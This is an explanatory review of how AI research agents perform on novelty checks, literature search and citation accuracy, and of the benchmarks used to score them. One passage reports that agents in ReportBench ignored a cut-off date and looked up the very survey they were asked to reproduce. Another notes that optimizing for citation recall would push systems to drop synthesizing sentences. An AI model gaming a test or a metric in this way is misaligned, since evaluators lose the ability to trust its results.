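
Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and they thought journals and conferences should not yet accept papers written entirely by AI. They still called the system a significant leap forward, mainly because it could produce a complete manuscript cheaply. They estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for similar work.

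They describe the system's faults, including its weak literature search, as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers" that developers will probably overcome. To support this forecast, they point to the rapid progress of language models and to the deep-research tools that Google and OpenAI had just released. They did not test it by changing the search or the language model. But elsewhere in the paper they call the system's inability to assess its own results critically "a fundamental limitation".

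The forecast seems reasonable for the search itself. Removing hyphens from queries would take a line of code, and showing the model more than ten results would not be much harder. It is less clear that these changes would fix the novelty check, which also depends on judging whether two ideas are the same. Beel himself raised this doubt in an August 2025 post for his research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025). He again blamed superficial keyword searches for the wrong labels, but added that semantic similarity tools are also far from adequate for judging whether ideas overlap, and that automated checks lack human experts' tacit knowledge.

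## 2025: missed prior work and false claims of novelty

If an agent wrongly labels an idea as new, the resulting paper may present another researcher's method as its own. In the Siegen tests, the researchers caught this only when they happened to recognize the idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for it systematically in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, presented in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They asked 13 experts to trace the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents.

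### Thirteen experts look for the source

Most of the documents were research proposals. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the 50 documents with an agent that Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024. The agent searches the literature and writes project plans but does not carry them out. The other 14 documents were published examples, four from Si's agent and ten from The AI Scientist.

In an earlier study, human experts rated ideas from Si's agent as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Those experts had no particular reason to suspect copying, but Gupta and Pruthi told their own experts to presume plagiarism and find the source. Twelve experts each assessed three of the new proposals, chosen from five to match their specialty, and often spent more than an hour on a single proposal.

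They scored each document from 1 to 5. A 1 meant it was completely novel, a 4 that it borrowed a significant part of its method from earlier work, and a 5 that its method corresponded one-to-one with an existing one. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They also asked the suspected source papers' authors to check the claims, and adjusted the scores to match the replies.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) had a verified score of 4 or 5. Including unverified claims, the total is 18 (36%). Only two documents received a 1.

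Gupta and Pruthi told the paper's peer reviewers that checking by the source authors had lowered the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. They also disclosed that Gupta was one of the 13 experts and had assessed ten of the published examples himself, giving six of them at least a 4 before the source authors replied. They regard 24% as a lower bound, since more experts per document might have found more sources. But the experts' instructions and their choice of documents could have raised the figure.

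"Plagiarism" is a strong word for these results, because the scale only measures how similar two methods are. It cannot show whether the language model reproduced a method from its training data or arrived at it independently, though the earlier researchers get no credit in either case.

### One method, matched part by part

One of the proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a method for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi match it to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, "Generating with Confidence". The steps correspond as follows:

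| Lin and colleagues' method | The generated proposal |
|---|---|
| Sample several answers to the same question | Generate several attempts at the same problem |
| Score the similarity of each pair of answers | Score how well each pair of attempts agree |
| Treat the answers as a graph, with similarity as the strength of each link | Build a graph in which agreement links the attempts |
| Trust an answer more if it has strong links to the others | Derive confidence from the links between attempts |

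The proposal differs in details, such as how it obtains and compares the attempts, but the overall procedure is the same. "Semantic resonance" is a new name for the procedure, so a search for that phrase would not lead to Lin's paper. A search for "uncertainty quantification" might, because both titles contain that phrase.

The experts also traced DualDiff, The AI Scientist's paper on "dual-expert denoising", to work by Byeongjun Park and colleagues. Park agreed that the methods were very similar, but did not think they were close enough to call plagiarism.

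### Detectors fail at finding the source

The flagged documents had already passed the agents' built-in checks. To test other detectors on cases with a known answer, Gupta and Pruthi had a GPT-4o-based agent write 480 more proposals that each copied the method of one paper. They then tried OpenScholar, a literature tool; Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker; and versions of GPT and Claude, with and without a Semantic Scholar search.

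None of them was accurate enough unless the researchers supplied the source paper. The main difficulty was finding that paper among millions, rather than recognizing the copy once the two texts were side by side. Turnitin is at a particular disadvantage because it looks for matching text, and these proposals described old methods in new words.

### Are human authors any better?

The team behind The AI Scientist disputed the findings, arguing in a 2025 *Nature* news feature that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make.

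The study can't settle this, because the experts did not examine any human-written documents. A peer reviewer raised the same objection. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to extract plagiarism complaints from old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers. The share of papers with a serious complaint ranged from 0.8% at ACL 2017 to 6.3% at ICLR 2017, far below 24%.

That comparison is weak. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism because, they argued, experts otherwise miss it. The past reviewers had no such instruction, so their complaints probably understate how often human authors reuse earlier work.

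Sakana's position has some support. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 160 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer had named earlier work that already established one of the claimed contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them. Human authors evidently do overclaim, and sometimes get published anyway. But the collection can't show how common these disputes are, because Liu and colleagues selected the papers for having them.

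Sakana's team is therefore right that human authors make the same mistake, but nobody has shown that they make it as often as AI does. A fair test would give experts a mix of human and AI proposals without telling them which is which. Gupta and Pruthi argue that even if the rates were equal, AI would make the problem worse because it makes such papers so easy to produce.

### Why a weaker search finds more "novel" ideas

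When a search misses an earlier paper with the same idea, the novelty check finds no match and counts this as evidence that the idea is new. The error always makes the idea look newer than it is, because a new idea has no earlier source to miss.

Suppose a share *k* of an agent's ideas are already known. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds the source of a known idea, *c* the chance that the model then recognizes the match, and *f* the chance that it wrongly rejects a new idea. The share of ideas labeled novel is:

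k(1 − rc) + (1 − k)(1 − f)

The search quality, *r*, appears only in the first term, which counts known ideas that pass as new. If *r* falls and nothing else changes, the only additional ideas that pass are known ones.

For example, suppose an agent checks 100 ideas, half of them known, with *c* at 90% and *f* at 10%. If its search finds 80% of the sources, it labels 14 known ideas and 45 new ones "novel", so 24% of those labels are wrong. If the search finds only 20%, the agent labels 41 known ideas and the same 45 new ones "novel", and 48% of the labels are wrong. The worse search raises the number of "novel" ideas from 59 to 86, so a developer who used that count to measure creativity would conclude that the agent had improved.

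A program's default settings can add to the problem. According to Liu and colleagues, CoI-Agent, a system that generates research ideas, counts an idea as novel if the search returns nothing. The first version of The AI Scientist is stricter in one respect, because it rejects an idea if the model reaches no verdict within ten rounds.

CoI-Agent also sends rejected ideas back for revision, with no limit on attempts. This is useful if the model changes the idea, but the model may change only the wording. If a check catches a known method 80% of the time, and each rewording is an independent attempt, the method has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

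### What happens when the source is in front of the check

Liu and colleagues also tested seven existing novelty checks. They had a language model rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four disguised proposals, 380 in total, with changes ranging from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. Each check received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, first with the source paper included and then without it.

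They also used 400 AI-generated ideas that a check should accept. Each idea had at least one contribution that later papers made, and a language model could find none of its contributions in the earlier literature supplied. The table shows how often each check rejected the proposals. The last row is ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check.

| Check | Copies rejected, source in pool | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
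|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| Si's agent | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's first version caught every copy, although the same check had approved all twelve ideas in the first Siegen test. Liu and colleagues had replaced its keyword search with a semantic search of at most 20 papers, so it was unlikely to miss the source. They had also replaced GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result suggests that the check's instructions were not the main problem in Siegen, but the effects of the new search and the new model can't be separated.

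The same check also rejected about half of the later-realized ideas. A failed search always makes an idea look newer, but a model's judgment can also make it look less new. Some of these rejections may be correct, because a language model assigned the labels and the ideas were new only relative to the papers in the pool. But CoI-Agent rejected only 4% of the same ideas while catching nearly all the copies, so a check can be strict without rejecting many good ideas.

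ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. Its results are good, but it did not clearly outperform CoI-Agent once Liu and colleagues accounted for related test cases. Because the pools are fixed, the audit also hardly tests search, which failed in Gupta and Pruthi's experiments.

In another test from the audit, Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals. The correct response was to pass the proposal and name the earlier paper. The AI Scientist's first version passed 18 and CoI-Agent passed 76, but neither named the earlier paper for any proposal it passed, because both name papers only when they reject an idea. This helps explain how mostly new proposals go forward without the citations they need.

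### Can a search decide what is original?

Joeran Beel, who led the first Siegen test, told *Nature* that reducing originality to an algorithmic search is simplistic. He compared novelty checks to Google Scholar. He had found in earlier research that citation counts and keyword placement strongly affect a paper's ranking there, often regardless of its merit.

Tests of language models as judges of novelty support his doubts about automated judgment. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested models on top- and bottom-rated ICLR submissions whose reviewers agreed about their originality. These should be easy cases. With a standard prompt, six models scored between 60.7 and 80.5 out of 100 on F1 averaged over the "novel" and "not novel" classes.

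The verdicts were also unstable. When the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, telling them that reviewers had found only one of them novel, without saying which, could change the verdict on more than half of the pairs. Giving the models five related abstracts didn't help much, changing their scores by between −2.0 and +5.2 points on a test set that mixed human and AI ideas.

Models have even more trouble with finer distinctions in novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduces *RINoBench*, a set of 1,381 research ideas that experts scored from 1 to 5 for novelty. The models gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that the best model's averaged F1 was only 17.1 out of 100. The models were typically off by about one point and mostly chose 3 or 4, so they rarely identified the least novel ideas, which a novelty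 check most needs to catch.

The human judgments used as a standard can also change once an idea is carried out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by experts or by a language model. Reviewers' scores, including those for novelty, fell significantly more after execution for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Experts who had rated AI ideas as more novel at the proposal stage may have been responding partly to how the ideas sounded.

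### Starting from doubt

Some newer systems try to avoid treating an empty search as proof of novelty. The agent in *pAI/MSc* (2026) assumes that its central claim is already known and searches for earlier work that shows this, using citation links as well as queries. If it finds such work, it must reformulate the contribution or show why the earlier work does not cover it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research proposals, tells its agents that finding no related work "almost always means the search was too narrow".

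*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that helps human reviewers, reports whether an earlier paper "can refute" each contribution's claim to novelty, "cannot refute" it or leaves the matter "unclear". It supports a refutation with quotations from both papers, so a reviewer can check the comparison. "Cannot refute" applies only to the papers the system examined, and a known idea will still get that verdict if the search misses its source.

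## 2025: tests of machine-written reviews and the measures they introduced

Literature reviews are harder to score than novelty checks. A novelty check produces a verdict that researchers can compare with a known answer, but two experts could cover the same topic well with different papers. Researchers have mostly either compared the machine's text with an existing review by experts or checked each sentence against the sources it cites.

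### Do the references exist?

Tang, Duan and Cai (2024) tested language models that could not search and so wrote every reference from memory. They presented the paper, *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, at the language-technology conference EMNLP in 2025. They chose this set-up because most researchers who use a chatbot for a literature review use it without a retrieval system. The results show what a language model can do before an agent gives it a search tool, so they are not scores for research agents.

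Five models were tested on 1,105 review articles from 2023, all from Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher whose 51 journals range from biology to social science. The models did three tasks for each article. They used its title and keywords to list the ten most relevant studies and, separately, to write an abstract. For the third task, they also received the real abstract and wrote a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations.

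To check a reference, a program searches Semantic Scholar for its title and first author and picks the closest match. It accepts the reference if the title is at least 80% right and one other detail, such as the year or journal, is also right. If the title is wrong, three other details have to match. The score is:

existence rate = references that match a real publication / references generated

Tang and colleagues call this "precision", but it doesn't measure relevance, so a real paper on an unrelated subject would count. Three people checked 100 of the references by hand, and the program's verdict matched the majority's 86% of the time. The table gives the results for the four larger models, along with the key points covered, which is a measure of content.

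| Model | Real references, list only | Real references, within a review | Key points covered in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.59% | 59.06% | 62.32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.33% | 52.81% | 56.02% |
| GPT-4o | 21.65% | 50.62% | 59.18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.25% | 28.91% | 38.82% |

Almost half the references from even the best model had no match in Semantic Scholar. Some may be real papers that the database lacks, but that can't explain why GPT-4o did less than half as well as Claude.

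The share of GPT-4o's references that exist more than doubled when it wrote a review around them instead of only listing them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the text and the references constrain each other. GPT-4o was also given the article's abstract for the review task but not for the list task, which could also explain some of the gain.

The real references tended to be famous ones, which models recall best. In mathematics, the subject with the highest existence rate, the real references Claude listed had 1,984 citations on average. Most of the real references were published between 2010 and 2020. A model can therefore raise its existence rate by citing only classics, but its review would then leave out recent work.

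The study also measures the share of generated references that appear in the human article's own bibliography. Claude scored 24.34% on the list task and 31.90% on the review task. Tang and colleagues call this "recall", but by their description they change only the set of papers they match against and still divide by the ten generated references, which would make it precision in the usual sense. The size of the scores also suggests precision, since ten references can cover at most a tenth of a bibliography with 100 entries. Their F1 combines this figure with the existence rate, so it cannot be compared with an F1 from a test of search.

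The matching is also unreliable when scores are low. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 8.28% for overlap with the experts' references but only 4.86% for existence, even though any paper the experts cited must exist.

### Does the text contain the important facts?

The last column of the table is an early version of fact coverage, which tests content instead of references:

fact coverage = key facts from the human text that the machine's text also states / key facts in the human text

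Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract ten key points from each human article, and GPT-4o then judged whether the generated review implied each one. The scores are probably somewhat generous, because the instructions to the models writing the reviews included the human article's abstract, where authors put their main points. A model could get part of its score by repeating that abstract.

The abstract-writing task shows how much such scores depend on the judge. TRUE, a tool for deciding whether one text is consistent with another, rated 78.90% of Claude's abstracts consistent with the human ones. GPT-4o rated 96.77% of the same abstracts consistent, and even 92.14% of those by Llama 3.2 3B. The models were given only a title and keywords, so they had no information about an article's conclusions unless they had memorized it. GPT-4o seems to have accepted abstracts that merely sounded compatible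 with the originals.

### How OpenScholar retrieves, drafts and checks

Invented references come largely from models that work from memory. OpenScholar, a system from Ai2 and the University of Washington, retrieves its sources before it writes. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe the system in detail in the preprint *OpenScholar*. *Nature* published the article in February 2026, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

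OpenScholar answers a scientific question in a few paragraphs with citations. It first gathers passages from three places. The system searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, which the developers cut into 250-word blocks, and takes the 100 blocks closest in meaning to the question. It also searches Semantic Scholar, using keywords because that search engine handles long questions badly, and runs a web search restricted to academic sites.

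This can produce hundreds of passages, so a second model ranks them. It is slower but more accurate than the first search, because it processes the question and passage together instead of computing their embeddings separately. The ranking also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go to the language model that writes the answer.

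That model writes a draft in which each citation points to a particular passage. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as a note that the answer covers only one type of task. If a comment is about missing material, the model writes a new query and retrieves more. It revises the draft once for each comment.

Finally, the same model checks whether the retrieved passages support every claim that needs a source, and adds missing citations. This gives readers something to look up. But the citations it adds point to passages that agree with sentences it had already written, and the claims may have come from somewhere else. The check is also not independent, because the model is checking its own text.

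Retrieval eliminated invented papers in the preprint's tests. GPT-4o without retrieval cited papers that did not exist 78.7% of the time in computer science and 94.8% of the time in biomedicine. OpenScholar with a small purpose-trained model cited none in either field.

### Scoring citation support

A real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. To test this, Asai and colleagues use two measures, which work much like precision and recall in a search:

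citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their cited sources fully support / all sentences that need a source

Suppose a review contains the sentence "Regular coffee drinkers sleep less than other people" and cites papers A and B for it. Paper A is a sleep survey that found this. Paper B is about coffee and blood pressure and doesn't mention sleep.

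One of the two citations supports the sentence, so citation precision is 1/2, or 50%. Paper A fully supports the sentence on its own, so citation recall is 1/1, or 100%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 67%. Removing the citation to paper B would bring all three scores to 100%. Asai and colleagues do check whether the other citations would be just as good without each one.

Suppose the sentence instead reads "Regular coffee drinkers sleep less and earn more", with the same two citations. Neither paper mentions earnings, so the sentence is no longer fully supported and recall drops to 0%. Precision depends on the rule used to judge citations. DeepScholar-Bench, a later test, counts a citation as good if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, so precision stays at 50%.

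Citation precision and citation recall mean little when reported separately. A sentence with no citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. A review that made 20 claims and cited one good source for one of them would have a citation precision of 100% and a citation recall of 5%.

Asai and colleagues point out that their scoring may be too strict, because a citation in one sentence often covers the next sentence too.

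### ScholarQABench and the expert comparison

ScholarQABench, the test set released with OpenScholar, has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 100 of the computer science questions, experts also listed the ingredients of a good answer, an average of 4.4 per question. Including these ingredients counts for 60% of an answer's correctness score, and general qualities such as length and expertise count for the other 40%. A version of GPT-4o awards the points.

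| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| PaperQA2, a literature agent using GPT-4o | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |

GPT-4o's answers on its own are almost as correct as PaperQA2's, but its citations are worthless. A language model can give many correct answers about a field without being able to identify their sources. Testing only correctness would not reveal this problem, and readers would not notice it unless they looked up the references.

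Asai and colleagues also removed parts of OpenScholar to see what each contributed. The GPT-4o version's citation F1 fell from 39.5 to 30.6 without the final citation check, and to 22.9 without the second ranking of passages. The pattern was the same for the small model, so ranking the passages again before giving them to the model improved its citations more than checking them at the end.

In the preprint's best-known result, experts compared human answers with machine-written ones. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their fields, taking an average of 56 minutes per answer. Those twelve and four other experts then judged the answers, though not to their own questions. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer 70.0% of the time and the human answer 23.2% of the time, with ties making up the rest. They preferred OpenScholar with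 the small model in 50.8% of comparisons, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 31.9%.

Length is an obvious possible explanation for the experts' preference, since the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the human ones. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten the answers to 50 questions to about the length of the human ones. Experts preferred the short versions to the human answers, or rated the two equal, in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full versions. The preprint doesn't report wins and ties separately for the short versions, so the win rate may have fallen, but length clearly doesn't fully explain the preference.

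A more serious limit is that the experts spent five minutes on each comparison, which is enough to read two answers but not to check a dozen citations in the original papers. They mentioned coverage in 29% of the explanations they gave for their choices, and citations in 9%. On the questions they judged, the GPT-4o version had a lower citation F1 than the small model, 37.5 against 42.8, yet it won far more often, so experts can evidently prefer an answer whose claims have weaker support.

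The specialists also wrote their answers in about an hour each, not as published reviews. The result therefore shows that OpenScholar can beat a specialist's quick answer to a question, but not that it could write a better related-work section than the specialist.

### Writing a related-work section from an abstract

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set a task closer to what a research agent has to do. The researchers took 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, all accepted at conferences, and gave each system only a paper's abstract. The system had to find earlier research and write the related-work section, which they compared with the paper's own. The papers were too new for the main model tested to have seen in training. Every system searched only arXiv, and a filter removed anything that had appeared after that paper.

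The human sections cite 23 papers on average. A language model divides these into important references and ones that the authors could have left out or replaced. This allows for the fact that no two experts would choose the same list:

reference coverage = important references that the system also cites / all important references

The labels are not very reliable, however. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 65.9% of references, while labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree on about half. The model also marked only about half of the references that the annotators considered important, so reference coverage gives a system no credit for finding the rest.

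Document importance is a measure of fame:

document importance = median citation count of the system's references / median citation count of the human authors' references, up to a maximum of 1

If the human authors' median reference has 200 citations and the system's has 25, the score is 12.5%. Patel and colleagues treat citation counts as a sign that a source is notable, but these counts are a poor guide to whether a section includes the closest competitor, which may be a few months old and have hardly any citations.

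The table shows three of the 14 systems. DeepScholar-ref is a simple pipeline that Patel and colleagues built. It searches repeatedly, filters out irrelevant papers, ranks the rest and writes the section from the best ones. The human figures for citation support are estimates from a small manual check.

| Measure | OpenAI Deep Research | Claude Opus 4 with search | DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude | Human authors |
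|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human text for organization | 85.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% | n/a |
| Fact coverage | 39.2% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 100% |
| Relevance of references | 62.9% | 58.3% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Reference coverage | 18.7% | 13.1% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Document importance | 12.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Citation precision | 39.9% | 70.1% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Citation recall | 13.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 85% |

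An LLM judge found OpenAI's sections better organized than the human ones 85.7% of the time, although they contained less than 40% of the facts. Organization is therefore a poor measure of content. Surprisingly, OpenAI's references also scored higher for relevance than the human authors' own. The judge grades each paper by itself against the topic, so it can mark down a paper from another field that human authors may cite because their work builds on its method.

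Patel and colleagues call their version of citation recall "claim coverage". It is more lenient than OpenScholar's because a source cited in the sentence before or after the claim also counts.

No system scored above 31% overall. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven measures (the seventh root of their product), so a single score near zero lowers it sharply. Here the low score is document importance. Without it, OpenAI's mean would rise from about 31% to 36%, and DeepScholar-ref's from about 29% to 51%, which would reverse their order. For readers who think it matters little how well known a reference is, the scores on the other measures are more useful than the total.

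### When the system has the right papers

Fact coverage can be low because the system did not find the important papers, or because it found them and left out what mattered. To separate these causes, Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref all the important references. Its fact coverage rose from 30.7% to 52.8%, and from 24.1% to 35.0% with the weaker Llama 4 model.

Better search would help a lot, but the system still missed nearly half the facts when it was given the essential papers. Some of the missing facts probably came from references labelled unimportant, which the system did not receive. Others may have been the human authors' own observations about the field. Even so, the system seems to have trouble choosing what to say about a set of papers, separately from its trouble finding them.

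In another variation, DeepScholar-ref used a commercial web search service instead of arXiv's own search. Its fact coverage rose from 30.7% to 44.4%, while its reference coverage barely changed, from 15.2% to 16.0%. Presumably, papers outside the expert's reference list contained the same facts. A low overlap with that list therefore doesn't prove that a review is uninformative. However, the review still fails to credit the missing papers, which matters in a related-work section.

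### Overlap with a survey's references

In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used whole surveys as the standard for agents' reports. They selected 100 of 678 peer-reviewed surveys, across different fields. A language model read each one and wrote the request that the survey would have answered, including a cut-off date. An agent then had to write a report in response.

Some agents ignored the cut-off date and looked up the original survey, so Li and colleagues added an instruction not to cite it. This safeguard is weaker than the filter in DeepScholar-Bench because an agent can follow the instruction and still read the survey.

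In July 2025, researchers collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep-research tools and from ordinary models that could use a search tool up to five times.

| System | References per report | Precision | Recall | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.89 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 78.87% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.42 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 72.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 6.74 | 33.7% | 2.1% | 73.67% |
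| OpenAI o3 with search | 12.26 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 31.43% |

The surveys have 153 references on average, so a report with ten references would have a recall below 7% even if the survey cited all ten. Li and colleagues therefore treat recall as a secondary measure. Low recall reflects worse on Gemini, which cited three times as many sources as OpenAI but found hardly any more of the papers the surveys cited. Ten good papers may be enough for a user who wants a starting point, but a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has already tried an idea cannot rely on a report that omits 96% of the papers an expert cited.

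The match rate in the last column is like citation support, but counts statements instead of citations. A program opens the page behind each link, and a model finds the passage closest to the statement and judges whether the two agree. The rate leaves out statements without a citation, so unsourced claims do not lower the score.

Two Gemini models checked each uncited statement by searching the web and voting three times each on whether it was true. OpenAI's uncited statements passed 95.83% of the time. That is higher than its match rate for cited statements, but the two rates measure different things, since a true statement with the wrong source attached fails the citation check but would pass the vote.

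In one error of this kind, OpenAI's report credited "Kulkarni et al." with a way of training models to write database queries and linked to a real paper that describes the technique. Kulkarni did not co-write that paper but had written another on the same subject. In a second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers and linked to a page that did not exist.

DeepScholar-Bench and ReportBench both tested OpenAI's tool in mid-2025. It found 18.7% of the important references on DeepScholar-Bench and 3.3% of the references on ReportBench. The gap is mainly due to ReportBench's much longer reference list. The tool's citation precision was 39.9% on DeepScholar-Bench, and 78.87% of its cited statements matched their sources on ReportBench. The tests differ in the task, the unit they count and how much of the source the judge sees, so a "citation accuracy" figure means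 little without the name of the test, and it is hard to say which of these two figures is closer to what a user would experience.

Developers have since replaced all the models that produced these scores. Patel and colleagues repeated their experiments on 200 newer papers in subjects including physics and economics, and reached the same main conclusions. Ai2 reports that the computer science part of ScholarQABench has since become ScholarQA-CS2, which belongs to a larger set of tests called AstaBench. Scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one.

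### A perfect score without any synthesis

Every one of these measures leaves room for a bad review:

| Measure | A review can score well and still |
|---|---|
| Existence rate | cite real papers that have nothing to do with the topic |
| Overlap with an expert's references | misreport every paper on the list |
| Document importance | leave out the newest rival method |
| Fact coverage | credit the facts to the wrong papers |
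| Citation precision | leave most of its claims without a source |
| Citation recall | ignore most of the literature |
| Expert preference | contain errors that the readers had no time to find |

Combining the measures closes many of these gaps, but one remains even if a system does well on all of them.

In the coffee example, a review might say, "Paper A found that coffee drinkers sleep less than other people. Paper C found no difference." Both papers exist and both sentences are accurate, so the existence rate, citation precision and citation recall are all 100%. If an expert's review cites the same two papers and reports the same two findings, reference coverage and fact coverage are also 100%. But the review doesn't mention that the findings conflict, so a reader doesn't learn what to believe about coffee and sleep.

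A better reviewer would add, "The results may differ because paper A surveyed students and paper C surveyed retired people." This is the only sentence in the passage that synthesizes the sources, and the only one that neither source fully supports, because neither paper mentions the other or explains the difference. A strict judge would mark it as unsupported, and citation recall would fall from 100% to 67%. Training a system to maximize citation recall would therefore teach it to leave such sentences out.

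The sentence could raise a system's fact coverage score if the expert's review made the same point and the model that extracts key facts selected it. But it would be one fact among many, so a system that listed the findings one by one would score only slightly lower without it.

*DEER* (2025), a later benchmark for expert-level reports, makes a similar criticism of ReportBench and DeepScholar-Bench. It argues that they focus on the choice of literature and on citation support, which are hardly enough to judge a report's overall quality. *AI for Auto-Research*, which covers developments up to June 2026, still lists reasoning about the relations between papers among the unsolved problems of automated reviews, along with faithful citation and complete coverage, though researchers now have formulas for measuring the last two.

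## April 2026: under-citation measured on 200 conference papers

The two Siegen tests covered only seven and five manuscripts, and the researchers did not compare the reference counts with those of human-written papers. In April 2026, a team at Google published *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026), a much larger study that makes this comparison. They present a system of the same name, which turns a researcher's notes into a finished paper, and a benchmark called PaperWritingBench, which uses 200 published conference papers. Every machine-written paper has a human-written counterpart about the same research, so the benchmark can show under-citation, which means citing far fewer relevant papers than comparable human work does.

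The same team built PaperOrchestra, designed the benchmark, set up the competing systems and ran the test. Some of its choices favour PaperOrchestra, but the main finding about under-citation does not depend on them.

### What the general claim rests on

Song and colleagues present under-citation as a general fact about autonomous research agents, writing that the agents rely on simple keyword searches and "produce shallow reviews with insufficient citations". Only one of the two studies they cite for this tested an agent. Beel and colleagues examined seven manuscripts on one topic by the first version of The AI Scientist, and found that it used keyword search and cited a median of five references. Tang and colleagues tested language models that could not search, so their results aren't evidence about keyword search. They also asked for ten references every time, so their counts can't show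 whether a model would cite too few if it chose the number itself.

The general claim therefore rested on one version of one agent. The new experiments add a second version, a wide range of topics and a human standard. They still don't show that keyword search is the cause, because the systems differ in many other ways.

Better evidence on keyword search comes from *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (May 2026), in which Sahu, Charlin and Pal tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. Keyword queries to scholarly indexes found only about 15% of the references, even with around 100,000 results. When the program also followed the bibliographies of the papers it had found, it recovered more than 80% within 10,000 candidates. Picking the right papers from such a pool is still hard, and the top 100 of the best ranking contained only 22% of the original references.

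This shows that keyword search misses many papers, but not that it makes a bibliography short. A keyword search usually returns more papers than an agent can use, so it can explain why an agent cites the wrong papers better than why it cites only five.

### Rebuilding the notes behind 200 papers

PaperWritingBench contains 100 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and 100 from ICLR 2025. The original lab notes were not available, so Song and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, reconstruct them from the finished papers. For each paper, it wrote a summary of the idea, about 590 words long in the main tests, and a log of the experiments with all the numbers. It left out the title, authors and citations. The systems also received the conference's template and rules, and the original paper's figures.

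Leaving out the citations does not remove the names of earlier methods. In one published example, from a paper about picking out objects in a video from sounds and written descriptions, the log lists the dataset, the training algorithm and seven earlier methods used for comparison. A writing system still has to find the corresponding papers, but it already has the names to search for. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can find competitors without being given their names, which is where the novelty checks failed.

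Three systems wrote papers from these notes, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro for the writing: PaperOrchestra, version 2 of The AI Scientist, and a single call to the language model. The AI Scientist here worked from the supplied notes instead of doing its own research. The single call received all the materials at once and returned a complete paper with its bibliography.

Song and colleagues left out several other systems, including CycleResearcher, which needs a ready-made reference list. That left The AI Scientist as the only research agent from another developer, and the evidence that agents in general under-cite still comes from two versions of the same product.

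All 200 papers were public before the test, so the language model may have seen them in training. To limit the effect of this, the researchers told every system to use only the supplied materials and not to rely on knowledge from training. But they also told the single call to search for influential papers and cite them, which conflicts with that ban. They mention no search tool for the single call, so its references probably came from training, and a model that followed the ban would cite very few papers.

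Song and colleagues argue that any leaked knowledge would help all the systems equally, because they share the same language models. But memory helps most when a system has no other source of information, as is the case for the single call.

### How PaperOrchestra finds its references

PaperOrchestra first plans its searches. A language model reads the notes and writes three to five queries for the introduction, meant to find 10 to 20 papers, such as surveys and the field's founding papers. For the related-work section, it sorts the field's methods into two to four groups and aims to find another 30 to 50 papers. It also guesses at a weakness of each group and writes queries to find papers that document it.

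Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model, then runs up to ten searches for candidate papers in parallel. It uses Google Search, so it is not limited to matching words in titles and abstracts.

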